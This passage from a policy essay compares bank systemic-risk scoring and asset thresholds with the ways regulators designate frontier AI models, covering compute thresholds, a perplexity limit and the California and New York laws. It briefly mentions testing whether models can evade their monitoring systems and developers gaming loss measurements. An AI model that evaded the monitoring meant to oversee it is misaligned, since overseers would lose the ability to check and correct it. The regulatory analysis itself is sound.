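Regulators chose the 20% weights by judgment. Very few global banks have failed, so there are too few cases to estimate statistically how much each category contributes to the damage. Equal weights at least avoid a long argument in which each bank asks for less weight on whatever it does most.

They are less equal than they look, though. The level 3 assets of all the banks in the sample came to only €756 billion at the end of 2024, less than 1% of total exposures, so an extra €1 billion of them is a much larger share of their total. It adds about 0.88 points to a bank's final score through the complexity category, roughly fifty times the 0.018 points that an extra €1 billion of ordinary exposures adds through the size category. Assets that are hard to value may well be more dangerous in a crisis, but that ratio follows from the size of the market rather than from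 a choice by the Committee. It also shows a bank where a given cut would lower its score most, which matters if the bank can change its figures just before the end of the year.

Double counting is another problem. A loan to a foreign bank adds to total exposures, claims on other financial firms and foreign claims, so it raises three category scores. The reasons for the categories also overlap. The Committee includes size partly because large banks are hard to replace, which the substitutability category is supposed to measure.

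All 13 indicators are amounts of money rather than ratios, so if a bank doubled everything it did, all of them would roughly double. Size therefore affects all five categories and has much more influence than its official 20% weight. This raises the question of why regulators collect the other 12 indicators if they mostly rise and fall with size.

There is a case for the double counting, which gives more weight to a loan to a foreign bank than to a mortgage at home. Losing the foreign loan can start a chain of losses across borders, and losing the mortgage usually doesn't. The extra indicators can also be defended, despite their correlation with size. They change little for most banks, but they make a great difference for the custody banks, which a size limit would miss. To make those few corrections, regulators have to collect detailed figures from every bank. The Committee's reporting instructions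 for the end-2024 figures are 60 pages long.

### A scorecard for two invented models

Suppose a regulator gives AI models a similar score, comparing 20 of them on five quantities: training compute, results on a safety evaluation, business users, end users and dependent services (products that would stop working if the model did). For the safety evaluation, the regulator counts how many of 100 dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a well-defended network, each model completes.

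Two of the 20 models, Basalt and Reed, are very different from each other. Basalt took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train and is extremely capable, but its provider sells it to only a few thousand companies. Reed took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the EU threshold, and hundreds of millions of people use it. All the figures are invented.

| Indicator | Total for 20 models | Basalt | Basalt's score | Reed | Reed's score |
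|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 2 × 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 | 1,500 | 5 × 10^24 | 25 |
| Dangerous tasks completed | 1,000 | 90 | 900 | 60 | 600 |
| Business users | 5 million | 5,000 | 10 | 600,000 | 1,200 |
| End users | 2 billion | 2 million | 10 | 300 million | 1,500 |
| Dependent services | 20,000 | 20 | 10 | 3,600 | 1,800 |

If the regulator gives each indicator a weight of 20%, Reed scores 1,025 and Basalt 486. If it instead gives 40% each to the two capability indicators, compute and the evaluations, and splits the remaining 20% equally between the other three, Reed scores 550 and Basalt 962. Basalt scores higher whenever the capability indicators together have more than about 63% of the weight, assuming that the regulator divides the weight equally within each group.

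A cut-off makes the problem worse. If 20 models shared the points equally, each would have 500, so a regulator that copied the Basel approach might set the cut-off near that score. With equal weights, that cut-off would leave out Basalt, the model that completes 90 of the 100 dangerous tasks.

Giving each indicator equal weight still favours use over capability, because three indicators measure use and two measure capability. The regulator decided this when it drew up the list. The three measures of use also overlap, much as the bank indicators do. For example, someone who books a holiday through an app built on Reed may count as an end user, and the app counts as a dependent service.

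The right order depends on the harm the regulator has in mind. Basalt is the greater worry if the danger is that someone uses a model to make a weapon, and Reed is if the danger is an outage or the same mistake repeated in thousands of products. Averaging makes little sense because it lets a low score on one of these dangers offset a high score on the other. A model that can help design a pathogen would get a lower average score if few companies had bought it, even though that makes it no safer.

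The Basel Committee can average its categories because they all help measure how much damage a bank's failure would do. Capability and dependence are separate questions, so AI regulators would do better to set a threshold for each and apply extra duties to any model that exceeds either one. The duties could also depend on which threshold the model exceeds. Testing for dangerous abilities and protection against theft would make sense for Basalt, while Reed's customers might gain more from a plan for outages.

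The AI Act already has some of this structure. Annex XIII lists criteria for both capabilities and impact, but doesn't weight them. The same four duties apply whether a model is designated for its capabilities or its impact.

### Data that AI regulators do not have

Anyone can check a bank's score from published figures, because banks with exposures above €200 billion must publish their 13 indicators and the Committee publishes the sample totals. Before publication, supervisors spend the summer checking the quality of the figures, because a correction by one bank changes the totals and therefore every other bank's score.

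An AI scorecard would have the same weakness without the checks. If Reed's provider doubled its reported number of users, every competitor's score would fall. The provider might not be lying, since one company can count weekly users and another monthly users. If people can download a model and run it themselves, its provider doesn't know how many people use it.

Dependent services would be the hardest to count. A hospital may buy software from a company that uses the model through a cloud platform, and the model's provider may see only the platform's account. The regulator would therefore have to collect figures from the companies that build on models as well as from the providers. Making those figures comparable would require detailed reporting instructions, which nobody has written yet.

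Another difficulty is that the peer group would change quickly. Most of the largest banks are the same from one year to the next, but a leading AI model can be obsolete within months. If a competitor trained a new model with 2 × 10^27 FLOP, the total in the table would double and Basalt's compute score would drop from 1,500 to 750, although Basalt would be as dangerous as before. Because scores based on shares depend on the rest of the market, they are useful for finding the most important firms but not for finding everything above a fixed level of danger.

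The regulator would also have to decide what counts as one model. Basel scores each banking group as a whole, so a bank cannot lower its score by splitting into subsidiaries. AI providers often sell a model in several sizes and versions. If the regulator scored each version separately, a provider could have most of the market even though each version had only a modest share.

Evaluations also go out of date. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, was for years the standard way to compare language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when the test came out in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot get much above 93% without cheating. A regulator that had written MMLU into law could no longer tell the leading models apart by their scores.

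Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* deals with this by using many benchmarks. A technique from school testing estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together, so new benchmarks can replace those that have become too easy. Anthropic has its own version for internal use. According to the online reference page *Epoch AI*, this version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

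An index of this kind is useful for ranking models, but it does not fit the Basel formula, which uses each bank's share of a world total. The zero on the index's scale is arbitrary, so a model that scores 140 is not twice as capable as one that scores 70, and a share of the world's total capability has no clear meaning. The invented scorecard avoids this problem by counting completed tasks, but a regulator then has to agree with the companies on which tasks to count.

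### Pachocki and Kaplan on pre-training loss

The debate between OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic's Kaplan about pre-training loss was also about how much a single metric can be relied on. They were discussing voluntary limits on development, but a regulator choosing a trigger for designation faces much the same question.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of what companies do to improve a model makes use of intelligence that it already gained by learning to predict text. If so, the quality of its predictions should be a good guide to progress. Loss measures that quality as an average over every token in a text that the model has not seen before:

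loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and lower is better for both. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time.

Pachocki wanted to base the common limits on perplexity "and other measurements". Developers would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models, by some concrete standard. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with perplexity that Pachocki himself raised: it is difficult to compare between companies, it doesn't correspond to any particular dangerous ability, it misses progress made after pre-training, and nobody knows how low it can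 go.

He also published the figures for 13 OpenAI models, measured on the same sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen about seven times faster. Mowshowitz points out that the loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, almost entirely through post-training. A regulator who looked only at loss would have missed most of that progress.

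Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December and used OpenAI's own models to make the point. The figures below come from Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. The capability scores are from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
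| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but is less capable than o3. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let o3 through. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

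Outsiders cannot check these scores because most of the benchmarks behind them are private. But the argument requires only that o3 is clearly more capable than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, not that the scores are exact.

Kaplan also objects that companies could easily cheat. According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report, he thinks a developer could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A model that never writes the letter Z gives it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the model's loss becomes infinite as soon as a Z appears in the test, even though the model could be excellent at everything else. An auditor would spot that trick at once. It would be harder to judge a company that changed how it divides text into tokens,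 or trained its model to predict several tokens at a time, because it might have good technical reasons.

Kaplan also worries that companies unable to improve pre-training under such a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen measure could therefore make models more dangerous even if companies stayed within the limit.

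In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit on perplexity would miss. He fitted a line to 19 downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch index from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the progress would have continued under a fixed limit (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

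That is a small sample, and Ivanov is not sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The result could also be too low as a forecast, because the companies in his sample were free to improve pre-training. Under a limit, they would have moved staff and computers to whatever they could still improve.

A more basic problem with ranking models by perplexity is that the model with the better perplexity is not always the more accurate one. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) examines when a comparison of perplexity picks the more accurate of two models. Perplexity depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy, so a model that gives its correct answers a probability of 60% can have a worse perplexity than one that gives them 95%, even if the first model is right slightly more often.

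Kaplan would share loss figures but add three other measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade the systems that monitor it, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors to work inside the companies, since outsiders cannot test a model that its developer has not released. Using several measures is closer to the Basel approach than to a single limit, but averaging the three would make no sense, because a model that is very good at evading monitoring is a problem whatever its other results.

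A scorecard would also need much more cooperation than measuring loss, which takes a single calculation on a fixed text. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fairly easily prepare one text for all companies to use. Testing whether a model can evade monitoring requires experts, access to the model and agreement about what counts as evasion. Larsen and colleagues think there are better ways to slow development than a limit on perplexity, but they support one despite its faults, partly because companies could adopt it soon and improve it later.

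Designation can rely on a weaker measure than a limit can, because a company whose model crosses the threshold only takes on extra duties and can keep working. Faisal quotes Kaplan as writing that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities, but no upper bound. A very low loss is therefore a good reason to impose extra duties, but a high loss is no reason to exempt a model. The Commission could use loss as an additional trigger alongside 10^25 FLOP, to catch efficiently trained models that fall below the compute threshold. A company could escape this trigger by making its loss look worse, but it would be no better off than it is now.

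## The $50 billion bank threshold and how fixed limits age

A second trigger would not stop the 10^25 FLOP threshold from going out of date. US banking law had the same problem. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act put stricter rules on every banking group with at least $50 billion in assets, but it did not index that figure, which stayed the same as prices and the economy grew. Congress raised it to $250 billion in 2018. Less than five years later, Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, and people still disagree about how much the lighter rules contributed.

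### Why Congress raised the threshold

The $50 billion threshold was easy to apply because large banks publish their total assets. Critics said it covered regional banks that posed little systemic risk. A bank of that size mostly took deposits and made ordinary loans, and was about one fortieth the size of JPMorgan Chase. Barney Frank, one of the Dodd-Frank Act's two namesakes, later agreed that the threshold was too low.

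The threshold was still $50 billion in 2018, when Congress passed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act. The new law raised the general threshold to $250 billion but allowed the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, to apply the stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion in assets (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Ageing accounts for only a small part of that increase. Nominal GDP, the economy's output at current prices, grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2018, so a threshold indexed to it from the start would have reached about $69 billion. The rest of the increase came from a judgement that the original number had been too low.

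In 2019 the Fed used its new discretion to sort banks with more than $100 billion in assets into four categories, described in American Banker's *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The eight US G-SIBs have the strictest rules. The next two categories start at $700 billion and $250 billion, though a smaller bank can fall into one of them if it does a lot of business abroad or relies heavily on short-term funding. Banks with $100 billion to $250 billion generally have the lightest rules, and Silicon Valley Bank was in this group.

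### What the Fed blamed for Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups, and their deposits grew so fast that its assets roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. In March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion in a day, and regulators closed it the next morning. Signature Bank failed two days later. The government then guaranteed every deposit at both banks under a legal exception for systemic risk, although both were below the general threshold of $250 billion.

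In its own review that April, the Federal Reserve (2023) found that the bank's directors and managers had failed to manage its risks, that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and that they had done too little to make it fix the problems they found. The fourth finding, as the think tank American Action Forum quotes it, was that the Fed's lighter rules after the 2018 law, together with a change in supervisory policy, had impeded effective supervision.

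The review said stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to RegReport's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). A bank with more capital and more cash can survive a larger loss or a longer run, but nobody can calculate whether SVB would have survived with more of both.

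According to the law firm Davis Polk, a separate report by the Fed's inspector general, its internal watchdog, criticises the supervisory staff more and does not blame a softer culture under Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes. The report attributes less intense supervision to the lighter rules only for the period when the bank had $50 billion to $100 billion in assets. The bank passed through this range on its way to $209 billion, so under the old threshold supervisors would have been watching it more closely before its fastest growth.

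Each of these accounts comes from someone with a stake in the matter. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review, was judging the policy of Quarles, his predecessor, as the broadcaster KQED noted at the time. Davis Polk advises banks. Michelle Bowman, who became the Fed's head of supervision in 2025, favours lighter rules. She commissioned an independent review, which found that examiners had been slow to act after they identified risks, according to 杨's Chinese news report *美联储拟大改银行监管机制，副主席Bowman：重组区域架构并调整资产门槛*.

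They do agree that supervisors found problems and acted too slowly, and a different threshold would not have fixed that. But the lighter rules left the bank with less capital and cash to fall back on while its supervisors hesitated. The AI Office could make the same mistake if it receives a worrying evaluation of a model well above 10^25 FLOP and does nothing.

Silicon Valley Bank got lighter rules because Congress and the Fed chose a threshold much higher than indexing would have produced. If the $50 billion threshold had grown with GDP since 2010, it would have been about $86 billion in 2022, less than half of the bank's assets.

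### The return of indexing

In January 2026, Bowman proposed indexing bank thresholds to nominal GDP, which she called "a simple solution". That same day, two House Republicans put forward a package that would do so, according to Banking Dive. In September, Senator Katie Britt prepared an indexing bill for the Senate (Williams, 2026, *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill*).

The Fed plans to raise its own thresholds without waiting for Congress, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters, as reported in PYMNTS's *Fed Prepares to Lift Thresholds That Trigger Stricter Bank Oversight* (2026). A Chinese report on the same story, 证券时报's *美联储，酝酿大动作* (2026), says the $100 billion threshold would likely rise to about $150 billion for some requirements, and the $700 billion threshold to about $960 billion. Only Congress can change some other thresholds, including the $100 billion threshold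 for stress tests.

The two figures cannot both match GDP growth exactly, since one is an increase of 50% and the other of 37%. Risk.net's analysis, *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, finds that a full adjustment would move five banks out of the category that starts at $250 billion and leave two others, Synchrony and Flagstar, below the $100 billion threshold.

Banks told Reuters that crossing the $100 billion threshold can cost them tens of millions of dollars a year in staff, systems and reporting. In testimony on 1 December, Bowman said that a fixed dollar threshold makes compliance more burdensome as the economy grows, even if a bank's relative size and risk stay the same. Some of the Fed's thresholds have not changed in four decades, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*. The Fed is now drafting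 a proposal to update them every five years.

The argument for indexing is sound for a bank that has only kept pace with inflation. But the Fed would be indexing from numbers it set in 2019 and criticised in its own review four years later. An automatic formula would preserve any flaws in those numbers, and officials would not have to defend them again.

### How many models exceed the compute thresholds

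The AI threshold is ageing faster. Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 publicly disclosed models that probably took at least 10^25 FLOP to train. Epoch thinks another 22 are below the threshold but can't rule them out. The first model on the list was GPT-4, from March 2023, so the number grew from one to 33 in little more than two years.

Most of these figures are estimates by outsiders. When a company has published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch infers it from benchmark scores. Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gives 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so with an error of that size the true figure could be 7 × 10^24, below the threshold. The list also covers models worldwide, including some that may never go on sale in the EU, and does not separately count versions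 fine-tuned from the same base model.

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed a given compute threshold by projecting the industry's total training compute and dividing it among models of different sizes in proportions based on past years. By the end of 2028, they expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26, a threshold from a US export rule that the government has since withdrawn. They also expect each year to add more models than the year before. Raising the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore reduce the AI Office's workload for a while but would not stop it from growing.

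A separate forecast, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), counts only notable models, such as those that advance the state of the art or have many users. It projects about 30 above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030.

| Epoch AI's scenario | Notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | about 10 | 61 |
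| Median: past trends continue | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more companies | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year. McCandlish's statement that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP is a reason to doubt that the count is rising this fast. Anthropic is only one company, but it makes some of the best models. If others have also learned to train capable models with less compute, the projected counts could turn out too high even if the number of very capable models grows as quickly as expected.

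A threshold tied to the largest training run would catch a much steadier number of models each year. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would catch 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. An office with a fixed number of staff could plan for that. Epoch, which counts only notable models, expects 11 a year near the largest run by 2030 in its median scenario, but its scenarios range from 3 to 56, so the number may be less steady than Kumar and Manning forecast.

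### A trigger of one tenth of the largest run

Suppose the law had always covered any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model released so far. At the end of 2024, the largest on Epoch's list was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would have been 5 × 10^24. In February 2025, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch puts at 4.6 × 10^26, and the threshold would have risen to 4.6 × 10^25 that day. The last column of the table adds a hypothetical training run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP.

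| Model | Estimated FLOP | End of 2024: trigger 5 × 10^24 | After Grok-3: trigger 4.6 × 10^25 | After the invented run: trigger 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Out | Out | Out |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | In | Out | Out |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5.0 × 10^25 | In | In | Out |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Not released | In | Out |
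| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Not released | In | Out |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | Not released | In | In |

Epoch gives a figure for 25 of its 33 models, and only six of those would have reached the trigger based on Grok-3. A decision by xAI would have freed Meta and Mistral from the extra duties for their models in the table, even though those models hadn't changed. Gemini 1.0 Ultra exceeds the trigger by less than 10%, which is far smaller than the likely error in the estimate.

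If the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, it grows almost tenfold in 18 months (4.6^1.5 ≈ 9.9). Even a provider that trained the largest model in the world would therefore be free of the duties about 18 months later, perhaps while millions of people were still using the model.

The problem gets worse if the leading companies start to need less compute, because a trigger based on the largest run so far can never fall. Suppose the invented run produces a disappointing model, and every leading company then switches to better methods and trains its next model with 10^26 FLOP. The trigger stays at 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law covers the disappointing model but none of the new ones.

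This could already be happening. If Sacks was right that some leading models took around 10^27 FLOP to train, a one-tenth rule would now set the trigger at 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models from 2026 would be below it.

The regulator could instead base the trigger on the largest training run of the past twelve months. Once the big run was more than a year old, the trigger would fall to 10^25, a tenth of the compute of the new models. It would then cover the new models, but it would also cover Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2 again. Their providers would regain duties they had lost, even though they had not changed the models.

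Either rule would also need a reliable figure for the largest run, which its developer may want to keep secret. A mistake about that company's compute would change the rules for every other company, whereas under a fixed threshold it would affect only the company itself. A provider planning a new model could not be sure whether the duties would apply, because a competitor might announce a larger model first.

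### What a relative measure hides

A G-SIB score has a similar limitation because it is based on each bank's share of the total. If every bank doubled its hard-to-value assets, no score would change, even though the whole system would be more exposed to a fall in their price.

The US rules partly show this because they calculate a second score for each G-SIB by multiplying dollar amounts by fixed coefficients. According to PolicyRisk's (2026) summary of a Fed proposal, these scores grew a cumulative 20 percentage points more than the relative scores from the end of 2019. The Fed would divide the coefficients by 1.2 to remove the difference, then index them to nominal GDP every year.

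The two scores use slightly different indicators, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of what the relative score misses. Some of the gap is surely inflation, which does not make a bank more dangerous. But if the largest banks also took on more risk together, the Fed's correction would remove that increase from the score too.

The Congressional Research Service's *Activities-Based Regulation and Systemic Risk* describes a related gap in rules that single out large firms. A crisis can also start when many small institutions suffer losses together, even if none of them stands out from its peers. More than 1,000 such institutions failed in the savings and loan crisis.

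The same could happen with AI models. In *Data on AI Models*, Epoch AI calls a model "frontier" if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. A regulator that used this test would cover ten models whether ten or a hundred could help someone make a weapon, and would still cover ten if all of them became twice as good at it in a year.

Epoch's definition uses a model's rank on the day of release, so it avoids one fault of the one-tenth rule. Llama 3.1 405B would still count as a frontier model after larger ones came out. This matters most for models that anyone can download, since every copy can still do what it could on the first day. But a later model with the same abilities might never reach the top ten, in which case its provider would have no extra duties.

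There is a case for ending the designation of old models. If someone can get better help from a newer model, an old one adds little danger, and defenders have newer models too. This argument works well for an ability such as writing persuasive propaganda, where many better models soon exist. It is less convincing if the newer models refuse dangerous requests but someone who has downloaded the old one can make it comply with a little retraining.

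The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Older models such as Llama 3.1 405B therefore stay above the threshold after they stop meeting the definition, and their providers remain subject to the duties unless they can rebut the presumption. This is useful if regulators are worried about what the models can do, but wasteful if they are worried only about the frontier.

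The combination works less well for efficient models below the threshold, because the Commission has to find them itself. Lawmakers could narrow this gap by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or a tenth of the largest recent training run, whichever is lower. If leading companies cut their largest training runs to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would fall to 5 × 10^24. This rule would still cover every model that the present threshold covers, but it would not address the growing number of models above 10^25 FLOP.

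### Indexing, scheduled review and expiry dates

Indexing the threshold to GDP suits banks fairly well. A bank's failure damages the economy around it, so it makes sense to measure the bank's size against that economy. Statisticians with no stake in the result publish GDP, and it changes slowly enough that updating the threshold every five years is sufficient.

AI has no equivalent of GDP, but a compute threshold could be indexed to the growth of the largest training runs, which would raise it, or to improvements in algorithmic efficiency, which would lower it. The table starts from 10^25 FLOP in 2023 and uses Epoch's 4.6-fold annual growth for the first index and the sixfold improvement estimated by Ho and colleagues for the second.

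| Year | Threshold that follows the largest runs | Threshold that follows efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 2024 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 2025 | 2.1 × 10^26 | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| 2026 | 9.7 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After three years, the two thresholds differ by a factor of about 21,000. The choice of index depends on whether the law is meant to follow the most advanced models or to cover every model with a certain level of ability. Legislators have to decide that before anyone can write a formula. Any error in the formula's growth rate would then compound every year.

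A scheduled review requires the regulator to decide by a set date whether the threshold still works, and to publish its reasons. The regulator can consider evidence that no index would include, such as McCandlish's disclosure or a small model that does unexpectedly well on dangerous tasks. The Commission can already change the compute threshold, but Article 51 sets no deadline for deciding whether to do so.

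A review can still go wrong if officials are short of time, hear mostly from the companies subject to the rules, or overcorrect after a long delay, as Congress arguably did in 2018. A schedule makes small changes more likely, since nobody has to wait eight years for the next chance. The Fed's five-year interval would be much too long for AI. If the compute needed for a given ability fell sixfold each year, it would fall by a factor of almost 8,000 between reviews. A year is probably the longest reasonable interval, and the Commission would also need to be able to act sooner if a new training method made the threshold outdated.

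An expiry date puts more pressure on the regulator, because the threshold lapses unless someone renews it. This stops an old number from surviving through neglect, but a company that wanted fewer duties would only have to delay the renewal. If the threshold lapsed without a replacement, the presumption would disappear for every model at once, and the Commission would have to designate each model individually.

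The law could avoid this by setting a stricter fallback. For example, the threshold could fall from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP if the Commission missed its deadline. More companies would then have to notify the Commission and argue about their models, so the industry would have a reason to want the review finished on time. The fallback would need to be strict enough to worry companies without giving the AI Office more models than it could examine.

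## California's and New York's frontier AI laws: tiers of duties without a designating authority

California already requires a yearly review of its compute threshold, although the officials who conduct it cannot change the number. A more basic difference from the EU's law is that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act sort developers into two tiers, with heavier duties for the larger ones, and leave each company to work out which tier it is in.

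### Who has to do what

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments, which bring the act close to SB 53, on 27 March 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

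The two laws now share their main definitions. These appear in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's copy of the Californian statute, and in the amended text from the New York State Senate. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

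| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Basic facts about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses | A safety framework, and summaries of the risk assessments for each new model |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months |
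| Honesty | No materially false statements about catastrophic risk | No materially false statements about following the framework |
| Staff (California only) | No retaliation against safety staff who report a serious danger | An anonymous internal channel for such reports |
| Registration (New York only) | None | A disclosure statement, renewed every two years, and a share of the regulator's costs |
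| Maximum fine | None specified | $1 million per violation in California; in New York, $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one |

Both laws cover catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. This is much narrower than the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which includes harm to fundamental rights.

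The lower tier is weaker than it looks because both laws set fines only for large developers. A smaller company that hides an incident breaks the law but owes no fine under it. Even for a company that has just qualified as a large developer, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue.

The upper tier's duties depend on what each company promises. A large developer writes its own framework, and the state's attorney general can sue it for not following that framework. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a company that writes a vague framework makes fewer commitments that the attorney general can enforce.

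### Companies that classify themselves

No official in either state decides that a company is a frontier developer. The duties therefore apply without a hearing or notice, and a company cannot delay them by contesting a decision. But the state may not notice if a company miscounts its compute.

New York comes closer to a public register. A large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). A week later the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The office has to publish a list of the companies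 that have filed, but it doesn't have to compile a list of those that should have. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a filing, on top of any fine the attorney general wins in court.

The revenue test also works with a delay, because it counts only the previous year's revenue. A frontier developer whose revenue grows from $100 million in 2025 to $2 billion in 2026 would stay in the lower tier for all of 2026, even if it releases its most important model that year.

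### Reviews without the power to change anything

By 1 January 2027, and each year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. SB 53 directs it to favour definitions that are simple, that a company can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Companies can easily apply the compute threshold before training, but outsiders struggle to verify it, as the tenfold disagreement between Sacks and McCandlish showed.

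The recommendations go to the legislature, which would have to pass a bill to adopt them. A bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028, by which time the compute needed for a given ability would have fallen about sixfold again. New York's office must include any updates it recommends in a yearly report, starting in 2028. In the EU, the Commission can change the threshold itself but has no deadline for considering a change.

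Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) notes that some people fear an agency with the power to update the rules would extend them far beyond what legislators intended, or would lack the knowledge to update them well. It suggests periodic reviews, fixed procedures and consistent timelines as safeguards. California adopted the periodic review but left decisions about updating the rules to the legislature.

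Congress could override both laws. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. In June, Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that more states were regulating AI six months after President Trump warned them against it. That month, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill to override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by September, when Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) described how the states had prepared for one. Both laws let officials accept a federal standard for reporting incidents in place of the state's own if it is equivalent or stricter.

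### How bank regulators use steps

California and New York use a single revenue threshold, and a company that crosses it takes on all the heavier duties at once. The Basel Committee instead raises a global bank's capital surcharge in steps as its score rises. The table's last column shows the extra capital for a bank with €1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets, a total in which safe assets count for less than risky ones.

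| Score | Surcharge | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|
| Below 130 | None | None |
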